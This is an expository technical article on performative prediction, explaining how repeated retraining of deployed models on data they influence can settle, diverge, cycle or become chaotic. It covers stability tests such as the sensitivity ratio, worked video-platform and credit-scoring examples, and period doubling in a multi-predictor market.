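# Instability and chaos in repeated model retraining, and how to detect them

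## What a retraining loop is and the ways it can behave

A retraining loop is the cycle in which an organisation deploys a machine-learning model, collects data that the model has influenced, trains a new model on those data and deploys it. For example, a video platform might predict how many minutes a visitor will spend on each video and show videos with high predictions more prominently. Visitors then watch those videos for longer, and the next model learns from the longer views. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses this example to divide watch time, which the platform records only as a total, into a part that comes from the video's quality and does not depend on the model, and a part that the prediction itself caused.

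Predictions of this sort are self-fulfilling, but others defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that names the fastest route out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave both kinds one mathematical form and named the subject performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. The idea is much older. According to a survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would disturb the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if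 the outcome responds to it without jumps.

Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Training on D(θ) picks the parameters with the lowest average loss, a score for how wrong the predictions are. Each deployed model therefore leads to a definite successor, G(θ), and the rule G is the retraining map:

θ(t+1) = G(θ(t))

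A stable point is a model that the map returns unchanged, θ* = G(θ*), because it already fits the data that its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data. Real platforms meet this condition only roughly, and finite samples add some noise to every retrain. But the assumption makes the loop's behavior well defined, because under a fixed rule the first model determines every later one.

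### A loop with one number

Suppose a single number x describes the model, say the predicted minutes for a typical video, and the retraining map is a straight line:

x(t+1) = s + b·x(t)

Here s is the watch time that the video earns by its quality, and b is the extra watch time that each predicted minute brings through prominence. Hardt derives this rule for models that minimise squared error when viewing responds to predictions in proportion. Unless b equals 1, the stable point is x* = s/(1 − b). Subtracting it from both sides gives

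x(t+1) − x* = b·(x(t) − x*)

so each retrain multiplies the deviation from the stable point by b, and t retrains multiply it by b to the power t. This factor is the loop multiplier. For a curved retraining map it is the slope at the stable point, and it describes the loop only for small deviations.

The table follows four loops through eight retrains, all with s = 1 and all starting from 0.

| b | Stable point | Start, then retrains 1 to 8 | Behaviour |
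|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0, 1, 1.80, 2.44, 2.95, 3.36, 3.69, 3.95, 4.16 | slow settling |
| −0.8 | 0.56 | 0, 1, 0.20, 0.84, 0.33, 0.74, 0.41, 0.67, 0.46 | damped alternation |
| 1.2 | −5 | 0, 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44, 9.93, 12.92, 16.50 | runaway growth |
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 0, 1, −0.20, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, −0.90, 2.08, −1.50 | growing alternation |

With b = 0.8, the prediction climbs towards 5 in ever smaller steps. Closing 99% of the initial gap takes 21 retrains, or nearly two years for a platform that retrains monthly. With b = −0.8, the gap closes at the same rate, but each model overshoots the stable point, in alternating directions. A traffic forecast can behave like this, because predicting a longer delay sends drivers elsewhere and so shortens the real delay. With b = 1.2, each extra minute predicted raises the real value by 1.2 minutes. A stable point still exists, at −5, but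 retraining from any other start moves away from it. With b = −1.2, each model overshoots the stable point by more than the last.

The first few values may not show whether a loop will settle. After two retrains, the loop with b = 0.8 is at 1.80 and the loop with b = 1.2 is at 2.20, and the two rises look much the same on a chart. The steps between successive models show the difference more clearly, because they shrink in the loop that settles (1, 0.8, 0.64) and grow in the loop that diverges (1, 1.2, 1.44).

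Perdomo and colleagues use this loop, with s = 1, to show that retraining can fail even with a well-behaved loss. When b is above 1, the models diverge to plus or minus infinity, depending on the starting value. At exactly b = 1, no stable point exists, and the prediction rises by 1 at every retrain. At b = −1, the other borderline value, a prediction that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while starting at 0.3 makes it alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. The slightest change in b makes these swings shrink or grow.

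A straight-line loop has no other behaviours, because it multiplies a deviation by the same b however large the deviation has become. It also multiplies by b the gap between two copies of the loop started from slightly different models. The gap closes if b is below 1 in size and widens if b is above 1, but when it widens, both copies are also heading to infinity. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) gives the general rule that a linear system can have bounded trajectories or sensitive dependence on its starting point, but not both. In models with many parameters, a matrix replaces b, and the loop can rotate slowly as well as alternate. Hardt shows that retraining still settles from every start if and only if all the matrix's eigenvalues, which play the part of b, are below 1 in size.

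### What limits do to a growing deviation

The quantities in a real retraining loop cannot grow forever. A probability lies between 0 and 1, an advertising budget runs out, and a visitor has a limited number of hours in the day. These limits do not remove the instability at the stable point, but they change what the loop does after it moves away from that point.

If the prediction in the runaway loop with b = 1.2 is capped at 10 minutes, the sequence climbs as before to 9.93, reaches 10 at the next retrain and stays there. If the loop with b = −1.2 is instead confined to values from 0 to 1, a start at 0 leads to 1. The next value would be −0.2, but the limit holds it at 0, and the loop then alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely. A start at 0.5, close to the stable point, gives 0.4, 0.52, 0.38, 0.55 and so on. The swings widen until, after thirteen retrains, the loop enters the same alternation.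 This is a lasting cycle, which means that the loop returns to the same model after a fixed number of retrains greater than one and repeats the sequence. Unlike the alternation at b = −1, this cycle persists when b changes slightly, and other starting points also lead to it.

Cycles also arise where people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools that give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, so the continuity that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on is missing. Farina and Perdomo's worked example, taken from Perdomo and colleagues, has an outcome of 1 when the prediction is at most one half and 0 when it is higher. Deploying a prediction of 0 produces the outcome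 1, so the next model predicts 1, which produces the outcome 0. No stable point exists. Every model in the sequence has a squared error of 1, the largest possible, while a constant prediction of one half would have an error of 0.25.

In a one-number loop, clipping a downward line produces at worst a two-step cycle, not chaos, because the map never turns back upwards. A chaotic map has to bend, so that it stretches small differences in some places and folds large values back into the permitted range. A platform's response might bend this way if, for instance, prominence increased viewing up to a point and then began to put visitors off. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, note that systems that move in discrete steps, as retraining does, need only one dimension for chaos, whereas systems that evolve continuously need at least three.

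*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that chaos is possible in performative prediction. It studies a setting where outcomes fall as predictions rise, and where each predictor's parameters are shares that add up to one, so they stay bounded. Repeated updating becomes chaotic once the predictors' combined influence on the outcome is large enough, and a single predictor with enough influence is sufficient. The predictors take a gradient step each round instead of refitting completely, so the theorem covers a process closely related to full retraining, but not full retraining itself. It also doesn't establish how often deployed systems reach such levels of influence.

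Divergence means that the models move away without bound, either in one direction or with alternating sign. Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion produced by a fixed rule, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly. A runaway loop is not chaotic because it is not bounded. *Synchronization of dynamical systems* (2018) notes that a system that blows up is unstable but not chaotic. Cycles are not chaotic either, however long they are, because they repeat. The fixed rule also excludes motion whose irregularity comes from outside, such as from sampling noise in the training data.

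The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. If a small gap d becomes roughly d·e^(λt) after t retrains, the exponent is λ. This rate needs its own measure because, as *Defining Chaos* (2015) explains, sensitive dependence in its usual mathematical sense requires only that nearby trajectories can move far apart, at any speed. In the straight-line loop, the exponent is the natural logarithm of the size of b, about −0.22 for b = 0.8 and +0.18 for b = 1.2. A positive exponent is therefore not sufficient evidence of chaos, since the runaway loop also has one. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the common working definition of chaos as a positive exponent in a system that stays bounded.

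The exponent limits how far ahead an operator can forecast. With an exponent of 0.5 per retrain, an error of one part in a thousand grows to the size of the whole signal in about fourteen retrains. Better measurement helps little, since making the error ten times smaller adds fewer than five retrains. Cycles are much easier to forecast because they repeat after one full period. Outcomes can differ too. In a simulated auction between programs that bid for advertisers, Anagnostides and colleagues found that average revenue and average value to the advertisers were both 2 when the bidding settled, close to 2 when it cycled, and far worse when it was chaotic. That is one small, constructed market, and the threshold example above shows that a cycle can also be harmful.

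### Bad steady states and outside drift

A sequence of retrained models can be stable and still settle on a bad result. Suppose one video earns 1 minute of watch time by its quality and gains 0.8 minutes for each predicted minute, so its prediction settles at 5 minutes. Another earns 2 minutes by its quality but gains only 0.5 minutes for each predicted minute, so its prediction settles at 4. The platform then ranks the first video higher, even though its quality earns less watch time. Later retraining doesn't correct the order, because each prediction matches the watch time that follows it. This result follows from Hardt's formula for feedback that differs between items. The capped runaway loop, which stays at its limit of 10 minutes, is another undesirable steady state.

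Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model. Another model may still have a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a known feature and partly on the prediction. If both influences have strength 0.2, retraining settles on a coefficient of 0.25, with a loss of 0.1875. The best coefficient, allowing for its own effect on the coin, is 0.33, with a loss of 0.1833. The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that outside such conditions neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and a loop can have several stable points. The point where it settles may then depend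 on which model the organisation launched first. A check for instability will miss these problems, because the retraining records look steady even when the loop has settled on a poor model.

Outside drift creates the opposite problem by making a stable loop look unstable. Tastes change, competitors enter and seasons pass regardless of which model is in use. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls change caused by the model performative drift, and change from any other source intrinsic drift. Both can occur at once, and ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart because they only detect that the data have changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift more finely, by which part of the data-generating process changed, and finds that different origins leave different patterns in simulated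 data.

Regular seasonal drift is the easiest kind to mistake for instability, because it can look exactly like a cycle. Suppose b = 0.5, well inside the stable range, and s alternates between 1 and 2 from one retrain to the next. This might happen if a platform retrained twice a year and people watched more video in winter. The predictions then alternate between 2.67 and 3.33 for as long as the seasons last. More generally, Hardt proves that a loop that would otherwise settle approaches a single periodic trajectory from every start when its environment is periodic. Someone who saw only the sequence of models could easily mistake this for a two-step instability. But if two copies of this loop started from different models, the distance between them would halve at every retrain, and both would end up high and low in the same seasons. In the clipped loop with b = −1.2, by contrast, copies that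 start at 0 and 1 stay in opposite phase permanently.

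## Checking before launch whether retraining will settle

Before launch, a team has no retraining records to study, but it can reason from its loss function and from how it expects people to respond to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test. The team writes down what the model predicts, which loss training minimises and how the data will change when the model changes. It then bounds three quantities and combines them into the sensitivity ratio ρ. If ρ is below 1, retraining settles on the same stable point wherever it starts. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but the team needs other evidence to tell whether it will.

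### The sensitivity ratio

The loss has to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount γ. For a data point z and any two models θ and θ′,

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each parameter. A strongly curved loss has a sharp minimum, so a small change in the data cannot move the minimum far. In a nearly flat loss, it can.

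Smoothness means that if a data point changes from z to z′ while the model stays the same, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times the distance between z and z′. Perdomo and colleagues also require the gradient to change smoothly with the model, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) states the same result without that requirement.

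Sensitivity, written ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth that must be reshaped into the other, W₁ is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel. For example, if a new model adds two minutes to every visit and changes nothing else, W₁ between the old and new data is 2.

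The sensitivity ratio is ρ = εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a retrain multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. To see why, take two models θ and θ′ with successors G(θ) and G(θ′). Let d be the distance between the successors, f the average loss on the data θ produces, and f′ the average loss on the data θ′ produces.

1. G(θ) minimises f. Since f has curvature of at least γ, its slope at G(θ′), in the direction leading away from G(θ), is at least γd.
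2. G(θ′) minimises f′, so f′ has no upward slope at that point in that direction. Otherwise, a step back towards G(θ) would lower the loss.
3. The two slopes therefore differ by at least γd. Only the data differ between f and f′, so smoothness and sensitivity limit the difference to β·ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Together these give γd ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

When ρ is below 1, every retrain brings any two models closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable point. After t retrains, the model's distance from that point is at most ρ^t times its initial distance.

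### A worked case

Suppose a video platform knows whether each video is long or short and whether it is new or old. It codes each fact as +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The model has one weight for each fact and predicts how far a video's watch time will be above or below the average. Training minimises half the squared error. The team expects each extra predicted minute to add 0.6 minutes of watch time, and the mix of videos to stay the same.

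- The curvature is 1, averaged over the four kinds of video. For a single video the loss is flat in one direction, because raising one weight and lowering the other can leave the prediction unchanged. This does no harm, since Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, point out that only the expected loss has to be strongly convex, provided that it is so on all the data the loop can produce.
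- The smoothness is 1.41. Only watch times respond to the model here, and a change of one minute in a watch time changes the gradient by the length of the video's feature vector, which is √2.
- The sensitivity is 0.6. Moving the weights by a distance of 1 changes predictions by at most one minute on average, and so changes viewing by at most 0.6 minutes.

The ratio is 0.6 × 1.41 / 1 = 0.85, so the loop must settle. The theorem guarantees that it closes 99% of the initial gap within 29 retrains. In general, the number of retrains needed depends heavily on how close ρ is to 1.

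| ρ | Retrains that guarantee closing 99% of the gap | Time with monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 44 | 3 years 8 months |
| 0.99 | 459 | 38 years |

Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, retraining with ρ = 0.99 could take more than a decade to settle. A loop can therefore pass the test and still be far from its stable point the whole time it is in use.

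These counts also assume unlimited data. For retraining on finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that the models reach a small region around the stable point, and their proof requires ρ to be below one half to leave room for sampling error. The number of samples they require grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is of little direct use for a model with hundreds of features.

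### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining in a simulated loan market. They used a public credit-scoring data set of 18,357 people, with ten features for each person. About 45% of the people had defaulted. Applicants could alter three features to lower their predicted risk: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Larger changes carried a larger penalty. An applicant's best response was to shift each of these features by ε times the model's weight on it, so ε is also the sensitivity of the data. The changes did not affect whether a person would default. The simulated bank then fitted a new logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the altered features.

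Perdomo and colleagues' penalty on large weights guaranteed a curvature of γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. The smoothness for these features is about 2.55 before any applicant reacts. The test therefore requires ε below roughly 0.02, and only ε = 0.01 met it among the settings in the main experiment. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, both alterable, the models swung back and forth at the larger ε.

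In a variant of the same experiment, the bank takes a single gradient step before each deployment instead of refitting completely. None of the runs met this variant's stricter condition, but those with small ε settled anyway, which suggests that these conditions are cautious. The experiment cannot show how cautious they are for a real lender, because the applicants followed a formula that Perdomo and colleagues chose.

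### Loops that fail the test but settle

On the video platform, retraining can settle even when ρ is above 1. If each extra predicted minute adds 0.8 minutes of viewing instead of 0.6, ρ rises to 1.13 and the guarantee no longer holds. But the new weights are then a constant plus 0.8 times the old weights, so every deviation still shrinks by a fifth at each retrain. The ratio is too high because the smoothness bound adds up the videos' effects as if they all pushed the weights in the same direction, when they partly cancel.

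When feedback is linear, so that retraining turns θ into a + Bθ for a fixed vector a and matrix B, Hardt's eigenvalue condition is exact and depends only on the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The sensitivity ratio must be at least the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector in a single retrain, which can be much larger than the spectral radius.

Suppose u and v are the deviations of two weights, one used on a platform's home page and the other in its search results. What people find through search affects what they later watch from the home page, but not the reverse:

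u(t+1) = 0.5·u(t) + 2·v(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5·v(t)

Starting from u = 0 and v = 1, the overall deviation is 1, and over the next six retrains it is 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00, 0.63 and 0.38. The first retrain more than doubles the deviation, so ρ must be above 2, but the loop still settles because both eigenvalues are 0.5. A team that watched only the first retrain could easily conclude that the loop was diverging.

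Hardt's condition also allows deployment to change the mix of people or items in the data in any way, as long as no kind disappears and no new kind enters. The model fits the average outcome for each kind, so it doesn't matter how common each kind is. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, counts all of these changes, so they can raise ε without making the loop less stable.

A team can use the exact condition only if it knows B and the model is flexible enough to represent the average outcomes. Real responses are rarely linear, and when they aren't, the eigenvalues can only be used to tell whether retraining will settle after small deviations. A ρ below 1 means it will settle after deviations of any size.

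### Loops that never settle

The test is stricter than necessary for many loops, but Perdomo and colleagues show that no weaker limit on ρ would guarantee that every loop settles. With squared error and a single number to predict, the smoothness equals the curvature, so ρ is the absolute value of the loop multiplier b. The straight-line loops with b = 1 and b = −1 therefore both have ρ = 1, and neither settles.

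Retraining can fail to settle when the loss has no curvature, even if the data hardly respond to the model. Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is y·θ, and the outcome is y = εθ for some ε > 0. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive, and the best model is then θ = −1. That model makes the outcome negative, so the next best model is θ = 1. Unless retraining starts at exactly θ = 0, it alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar alternation for a loss that has curvature but also a sharp kink, so smoothness is necessary too.

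Cutoffs cause a different failure. In the example where the outcome flips when the prediction passes one half, predictions of 0.4999 and 0.5001 lead to opposite outcomes. The data move by 1 while the prediction moves by 0.0002, a ratio of 5,000, and closer pairs give larger ratios. No finite ε bounds these ratios, so the test fails whatever loss the team chooses. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak and gradual influence "patently false in practice". They cite physicians who treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, which makes the chance of illness jump there. They also cite similar evidence from education and online search.

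A cutoff's effect on a whole population depends on how many people score near it. Suppose treatment lowers the chance of illness by 20 percentage points, and 3% of patients score within one point below the cutoff. If a new model raises every score by one point, those patients get treated and the overall illness rate falls by 0.6 percentage points. This response is strong but finite, because patients cross the cutoff a few at a time. If a simple scoring rule gives thousands of patients the same score, they cross together and the data jump. A team can check for this before launch by plotting the expected scores around every cutoff that people will act on.

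### Whether a better method could find the stable point

If a loop fails the test, computing the stable point directly instead of retraining can also be hard. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable point exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within fixed limits. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1.

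PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be extremely hard to find. The standard picture is an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path. An end must exist because the network is finite, but the path may pass through more points than any computer could visit. The class includes the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, which Anagnostides and colleagues consider unlikely.

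Where the hardness begins depends on how accurate the answer has to be. If the team accepts a model stable to within a tolerance τ, the proof covers ratios up to 1 + τ/0.0147, or about 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001. Anagnostides and colleagues provide a fast method for when ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller amount, roughly the fourth power of the tolerance.

Their proof holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. Ordinary linear algebra gives the stable point in Hardt's linear loops, but Anagnostides and colleagues keep every parameter between 0 and 1, so retraining sets any value that would leave this range to the nearest limit. A solver then has to work out which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

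The result concerns worst-case loops, and it doesn't show that a particular system with ρ = 1.1 is unstable or that its stable point is hard to find. The two-weight platform has ρ = 1.13 and closes 99% of the gap in 21 retrains. But a team cannot expect one training schedule to make every loop above the threshold settle. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about a loop only by retraining needs exponentially many retrains in the worst case.

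Kehrenberg and colleagues note that checking whether a candidate model is stable is much easier than finding a stable one, because the check takes only one deployment and one retrain. Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness of finding a stable model by deploying a random mixture of models, one of the remedies for an unstable loop. When ρ is at most 1 and the parameters are bounded, the average of their mixture is itself a stable model, even in the borderline case ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

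### Looser conditions

Neural networks fail the original test at the first step, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measure the distance between two models by their predictions instead. People usually react to predictions and never see the parameters, and common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the predictions. Retraining then settles if

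√(C·k)·M/γ < 1

Here γ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the predictions, and M is its steepest slope. The number C limits how much rarer deployment can make any kind of case, so it is at most 2 if no kind becomes less than half as common. The number k is the sensitivity of the data, measured by the χ² divergence, which compares the probability of every data point under two distributions. This measure is stricter than the Wasserstein distance, since it is infinite when one model leads to data that could never occur under the other. Mofakhami and colleagues show that this strictness is necessary with an example in which the Wasserstein version of the condition holds but retraining still alternates between two models forever.

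The formula applies when averaging the predictions of two models always gives another model that training could choose. This is generally not true of networks of fixed size. For such networks, trained with squared error, the left-hand side of the formula doubles, and retraining only brings the predictions within some distance of the stable ones. That distance is smaller for networks that fit the data better. Mofakhami and colleagues left this distinction out of the conference version of their theorem and added it in a later correction, so a team should use the later version.

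A credit-scoring experiment tested the theory on a small network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants replaced the features they could change with those of another applicant chosen at random. The chance of rejection was the model's prediction, which ranged from 0 to 1 − δ, plus a constant δ. In this setup, the theory guarantees that retraining will settle if δ is above 0.67. Retraining did settle when δ was 0.7 or 0.9, and the theory makes no prediction for the other two values tested, 0.1 and 0.4. But at δ = 0.7, every applicant has at least a 70% chance of rejection whatever the model predicts, so the guarantee mainly covers networks whose predictions have little influence on the outcome.

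Including older data in training can loosen the condition a little. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on the average of the last two rounds of data raises the limit in prediction space from 1 to about 1.155.

Data that the model does not influence can help much more. Lee and Zrnic study loops in which a share α of the data comes from a source that the model does not affect, such as visitors who follow a direct link to a video. Each retrain multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α)ρ. A loop with ρ = 1.5 settles if more than a third of its data comes from such a source.

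The outside source may drift, however, and the stable point then moves with it. If α is 0.4 in this loop, the multiplier is 0.9, and the deployed model can trail the stable point by up to ten units when that point moves by one unit between retrains. With a multiplier of 0.5, it would trail by at most two. A loop that is only just stable therefore follows a drifting source poorly.

### What a team can measure

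A team can usually calculate γ and β from its loss function and the range of its data. Determining ε is harder because it must hold for every pair of models that training might produce, including pairs nobody has deployed. Comparing the data from two deployed models gives a ratio that is only a lower bound on ε. More comparisons can raise that bound, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. A team therefore cannot use its records to show that ρ is below 1. It may be able to show that ρ is above 1, but that does not prove instability.

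Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected data on how real data responds to a range of deployed models. Such a data set would cover only the models someone had tried and would be tied to one type of model, and gathering it could be very expensive or unethical. Experiments in this area therefore use invented responses, often added to real data, as in the two credit-scoring studies.

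The theory also assumes that people have finished responding to one model before the next retraining. Traffic may adjust to a navigation service within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn what a new model rewards, and defaults take years to appear. A lender that retrains every quarter collects data from people who are still reacting to several earlier models.

Some newer definitions of sensitivity use quantities that a team can more easily observe. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines it by how much prediction errors differ between the data from two deployed models. A team can estimate that difference from labelled samples, although a few deployments are not enough to establish an upper limit on sensitivity.

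For most teams, the calculation is more useful for finding weak points in a design than for certifying it. It can show that many cases lie close to a cutoff, that the loss has almost no curvature, or that there is too little data from outside the model's influence. A team can address all three before launch. If a pessimistic guess for ε still gives a ρ well below one half, the loop will probably settle. Otherwise, the team should plan to estimate the loop multiplier from its first few retrains, and keep every deployed model and its data to do so.

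## How a retraining loop passes from steady to cyclic to chaotic

Piliouras and Yu analyze several predictors forecasting the same outcome, in a setup small enough to work through by hand. As the predictors' combined influence on the outcome grows, the model they share first settles at a stable point, then cycles every two, four and eight steps, and finally becomes chaotic.

### A market that moves against its forecasters

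Piliouras and Yu's motivating example is hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. Each fund's forecast is a weighted sum of two features, with weight x on the first and 1 − x on the second, where x is between 0 and 1. In their simulation, the features are independent, with mean zero and variances of 3 and 7. The outcome is random noise minus L times the forecast, where L is the combined influence of all the funds. If L is 14, raising every forecast by 1 lowers the outcome by 14.

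The predictors start from the same x and adjust it in rounds. In each round they measure how steeply their squared error rises with each weight, treating the latest data as fixed. The slope is 6(1 + L)x for the first weight and 14(1 + L)(1 − x) for the second, so the difference between them is 20(1 + L)(x − 0.7). They then multiply each weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is the learning rate, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. This rule is known as exponentiated gradient or multiplicative weights. It gives the retraining map

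x → x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(u(x − v)))

with u = 20η(1 + L) and v = 0.7. The stable point is x = v, where the two slopes are equal. Above it the exponential is larger than 1 and x falls, and below it x rises. The number u sets how hard the loop corrects.

The map becomes much simpler in log-odds, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), because the update is then a subtraction:

z(t+1) = z(t) − u·(x(t) − v)

A small change in z changes x by x(1 − x) times as much. One update therefore multiplies a small gap in z by 1 − u·x(1 − x). At the stable point this factor is the loop multiplier:

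b = 1 − u·v(1 − v) = 1 − 0.21u

The loop loses stability when b falls below −1, which happens at u = 2/(v(1 − v)), or about 9.5. With η = 0.05, u is 1 + L, so the limit on L is about 8.5. If every fund had an influence of 0.5, the market would settle with 17 funds but not with 18.

### Period doubling

The table follows the loop as L rises, with η = 0.05 throughout.

| L | u | Where the loop ends up |
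|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.7, reached almost at once (b = −0.05) |
| 8 | 9 | 0.7, after a long alternation (b = −0.89) |
| 11 | 12 | 0.937, 0.463, repeating |
| 12.5 | 13.5 | 0.917, 0.371, 0.980, 0.532, repeating |
| 13 | 14 | 0.918, 0.346, 0.987, 0.575, 0.886, 0.365, 0.984, 0.539, repeating |
| 14 | 15 | no repetition |

Just past L = 8.5, each update overshoots the stable point by more than the last. The swings stop growing because x(1 − x) is small near 0 and 1, so the weight responds less as it approaches either end. The loop then settles into a two-step cycle.

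That cycle also has a multiplier, the product of the factors 1 − u·x(1 − x) at its two values. At L = 11 the factors are 0.29 and −1.98, and their product is −0.57, so small deviations from the cycle die out. When L reaches about 11.9, the product passes −1 and the two-step cycle becomes unstable in the same way as the stable point did. Each of its values splits into two, giving a four-step cycle. That cycle later gives way to an eight-step one, and so on, in a process called period doubling.

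The doublings get closer together as L increases. The first two are about 3.4 units apart, but all the later ones fit into little more than one further unit, and the sequence is complete just above L = 13. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied the same map in *The route to chaos in routing games* and found that each gap was about 4.669 times smaller than the one before. This ratio, known as Feigenbaum's constant, also appears in many unrelated systems. If an operator's influence is growing steadily, a two-step cycle may last a long time, but a four-step cycle would mean that chaos is close.

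The average of each cycle in the table is 0.7. Chotibut and colleagues prove that this holds for every trajectory that starts strictly between 0 and 1, including chaotic ones. Adding up the updates to the log-odds z over T rounds gives z(T) − z(0) = −u × (the sum of all the deviations x − v). The left side stays bounded, so the average deviation shrinks to zero as T grows. A yearly average of the model's weights would therefore look healthy even in a loop that never settles, but the errors would look worse. Over the first twenty retrains at L = 14, starting from 0.2, the average squared error is about a third higher than at the stable point.

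### Chaos at L = 14

Piliouras and Yu ran the loop for 100 rounds with L = 14, η = 0.05 and a start at 0.2. The first values are

0.2, 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965, 0.340, 0.991, 0.591, 0.881, 0.329, 0.992, 0.615, 0.852

The sequence never repeats, but from the second retrain on it always alternates between values above and below 0.7. The low values stay between 0.297 and 0.684 and the high ones between 0.734 and 0.994, and the map sends each of these bands into the other. An operator could predict years ahead whether a given model will be high or low, but not how high or how low. On a chart, this chaos could easily be mistaken for a two-step cycle with some noise. At an L slightly above 14, the bands merge and the strict alternation ends.

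A twin run shows the sensitivity to the starting point. This one starts at 0.201 instead of 0.2.

| Retrain | First run | Twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.394 | 0.396 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 0.329 | 0.315 | 0.014 |
| 13 | 0.615 | 0.645 | 0.031 |
| 15 | 0.371 | 0.460 | 0.089 |
| 17 | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.166 |
| 19 | 0.300 | 0.557 | 0.257 |

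The gap first shrinks fiftyfold, because both runs jump to values near 1, where the map shrinks differences in x. Someone who compared the twins after one retrain would have concluded that the loop was stable. The gap shrinks this way at every high value, so the table shows mostly low values. By retrain 19 the gap is more than half the width of the low band, so it can't grow much more.

### Calculating the Lyapunov exponent

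When the map is known, the Lyapunov exponent takes no twin run. It is the average, along the trajectory, of the logarithm of the factor by which each update stretches a small gap:

λ = average of ln|1 − u·x(1 − x)|

| x | 1 − u·x(1 − x) | Logarithm of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.998 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 0.838 | −1.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.394 | −2.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.985 | 0.77 | −0.26 |
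| 0.472 | −2.74 | 1.01 |
| 0.965 | 0.49 | −0.72 |

Updates from the middle of the range stretch the gap by a factor of up to 2.75, and most updates from near the top shrink it. The stretching outweighs the shrinking. The average is 0.23 over the first twenty retrains and close to 0.3 over a hundred, so a small gap doubles every two or three retrains. In the two-step cycle at L = 11, the same formula gives −0.28, so small gaps halve about every two and a half retrains.

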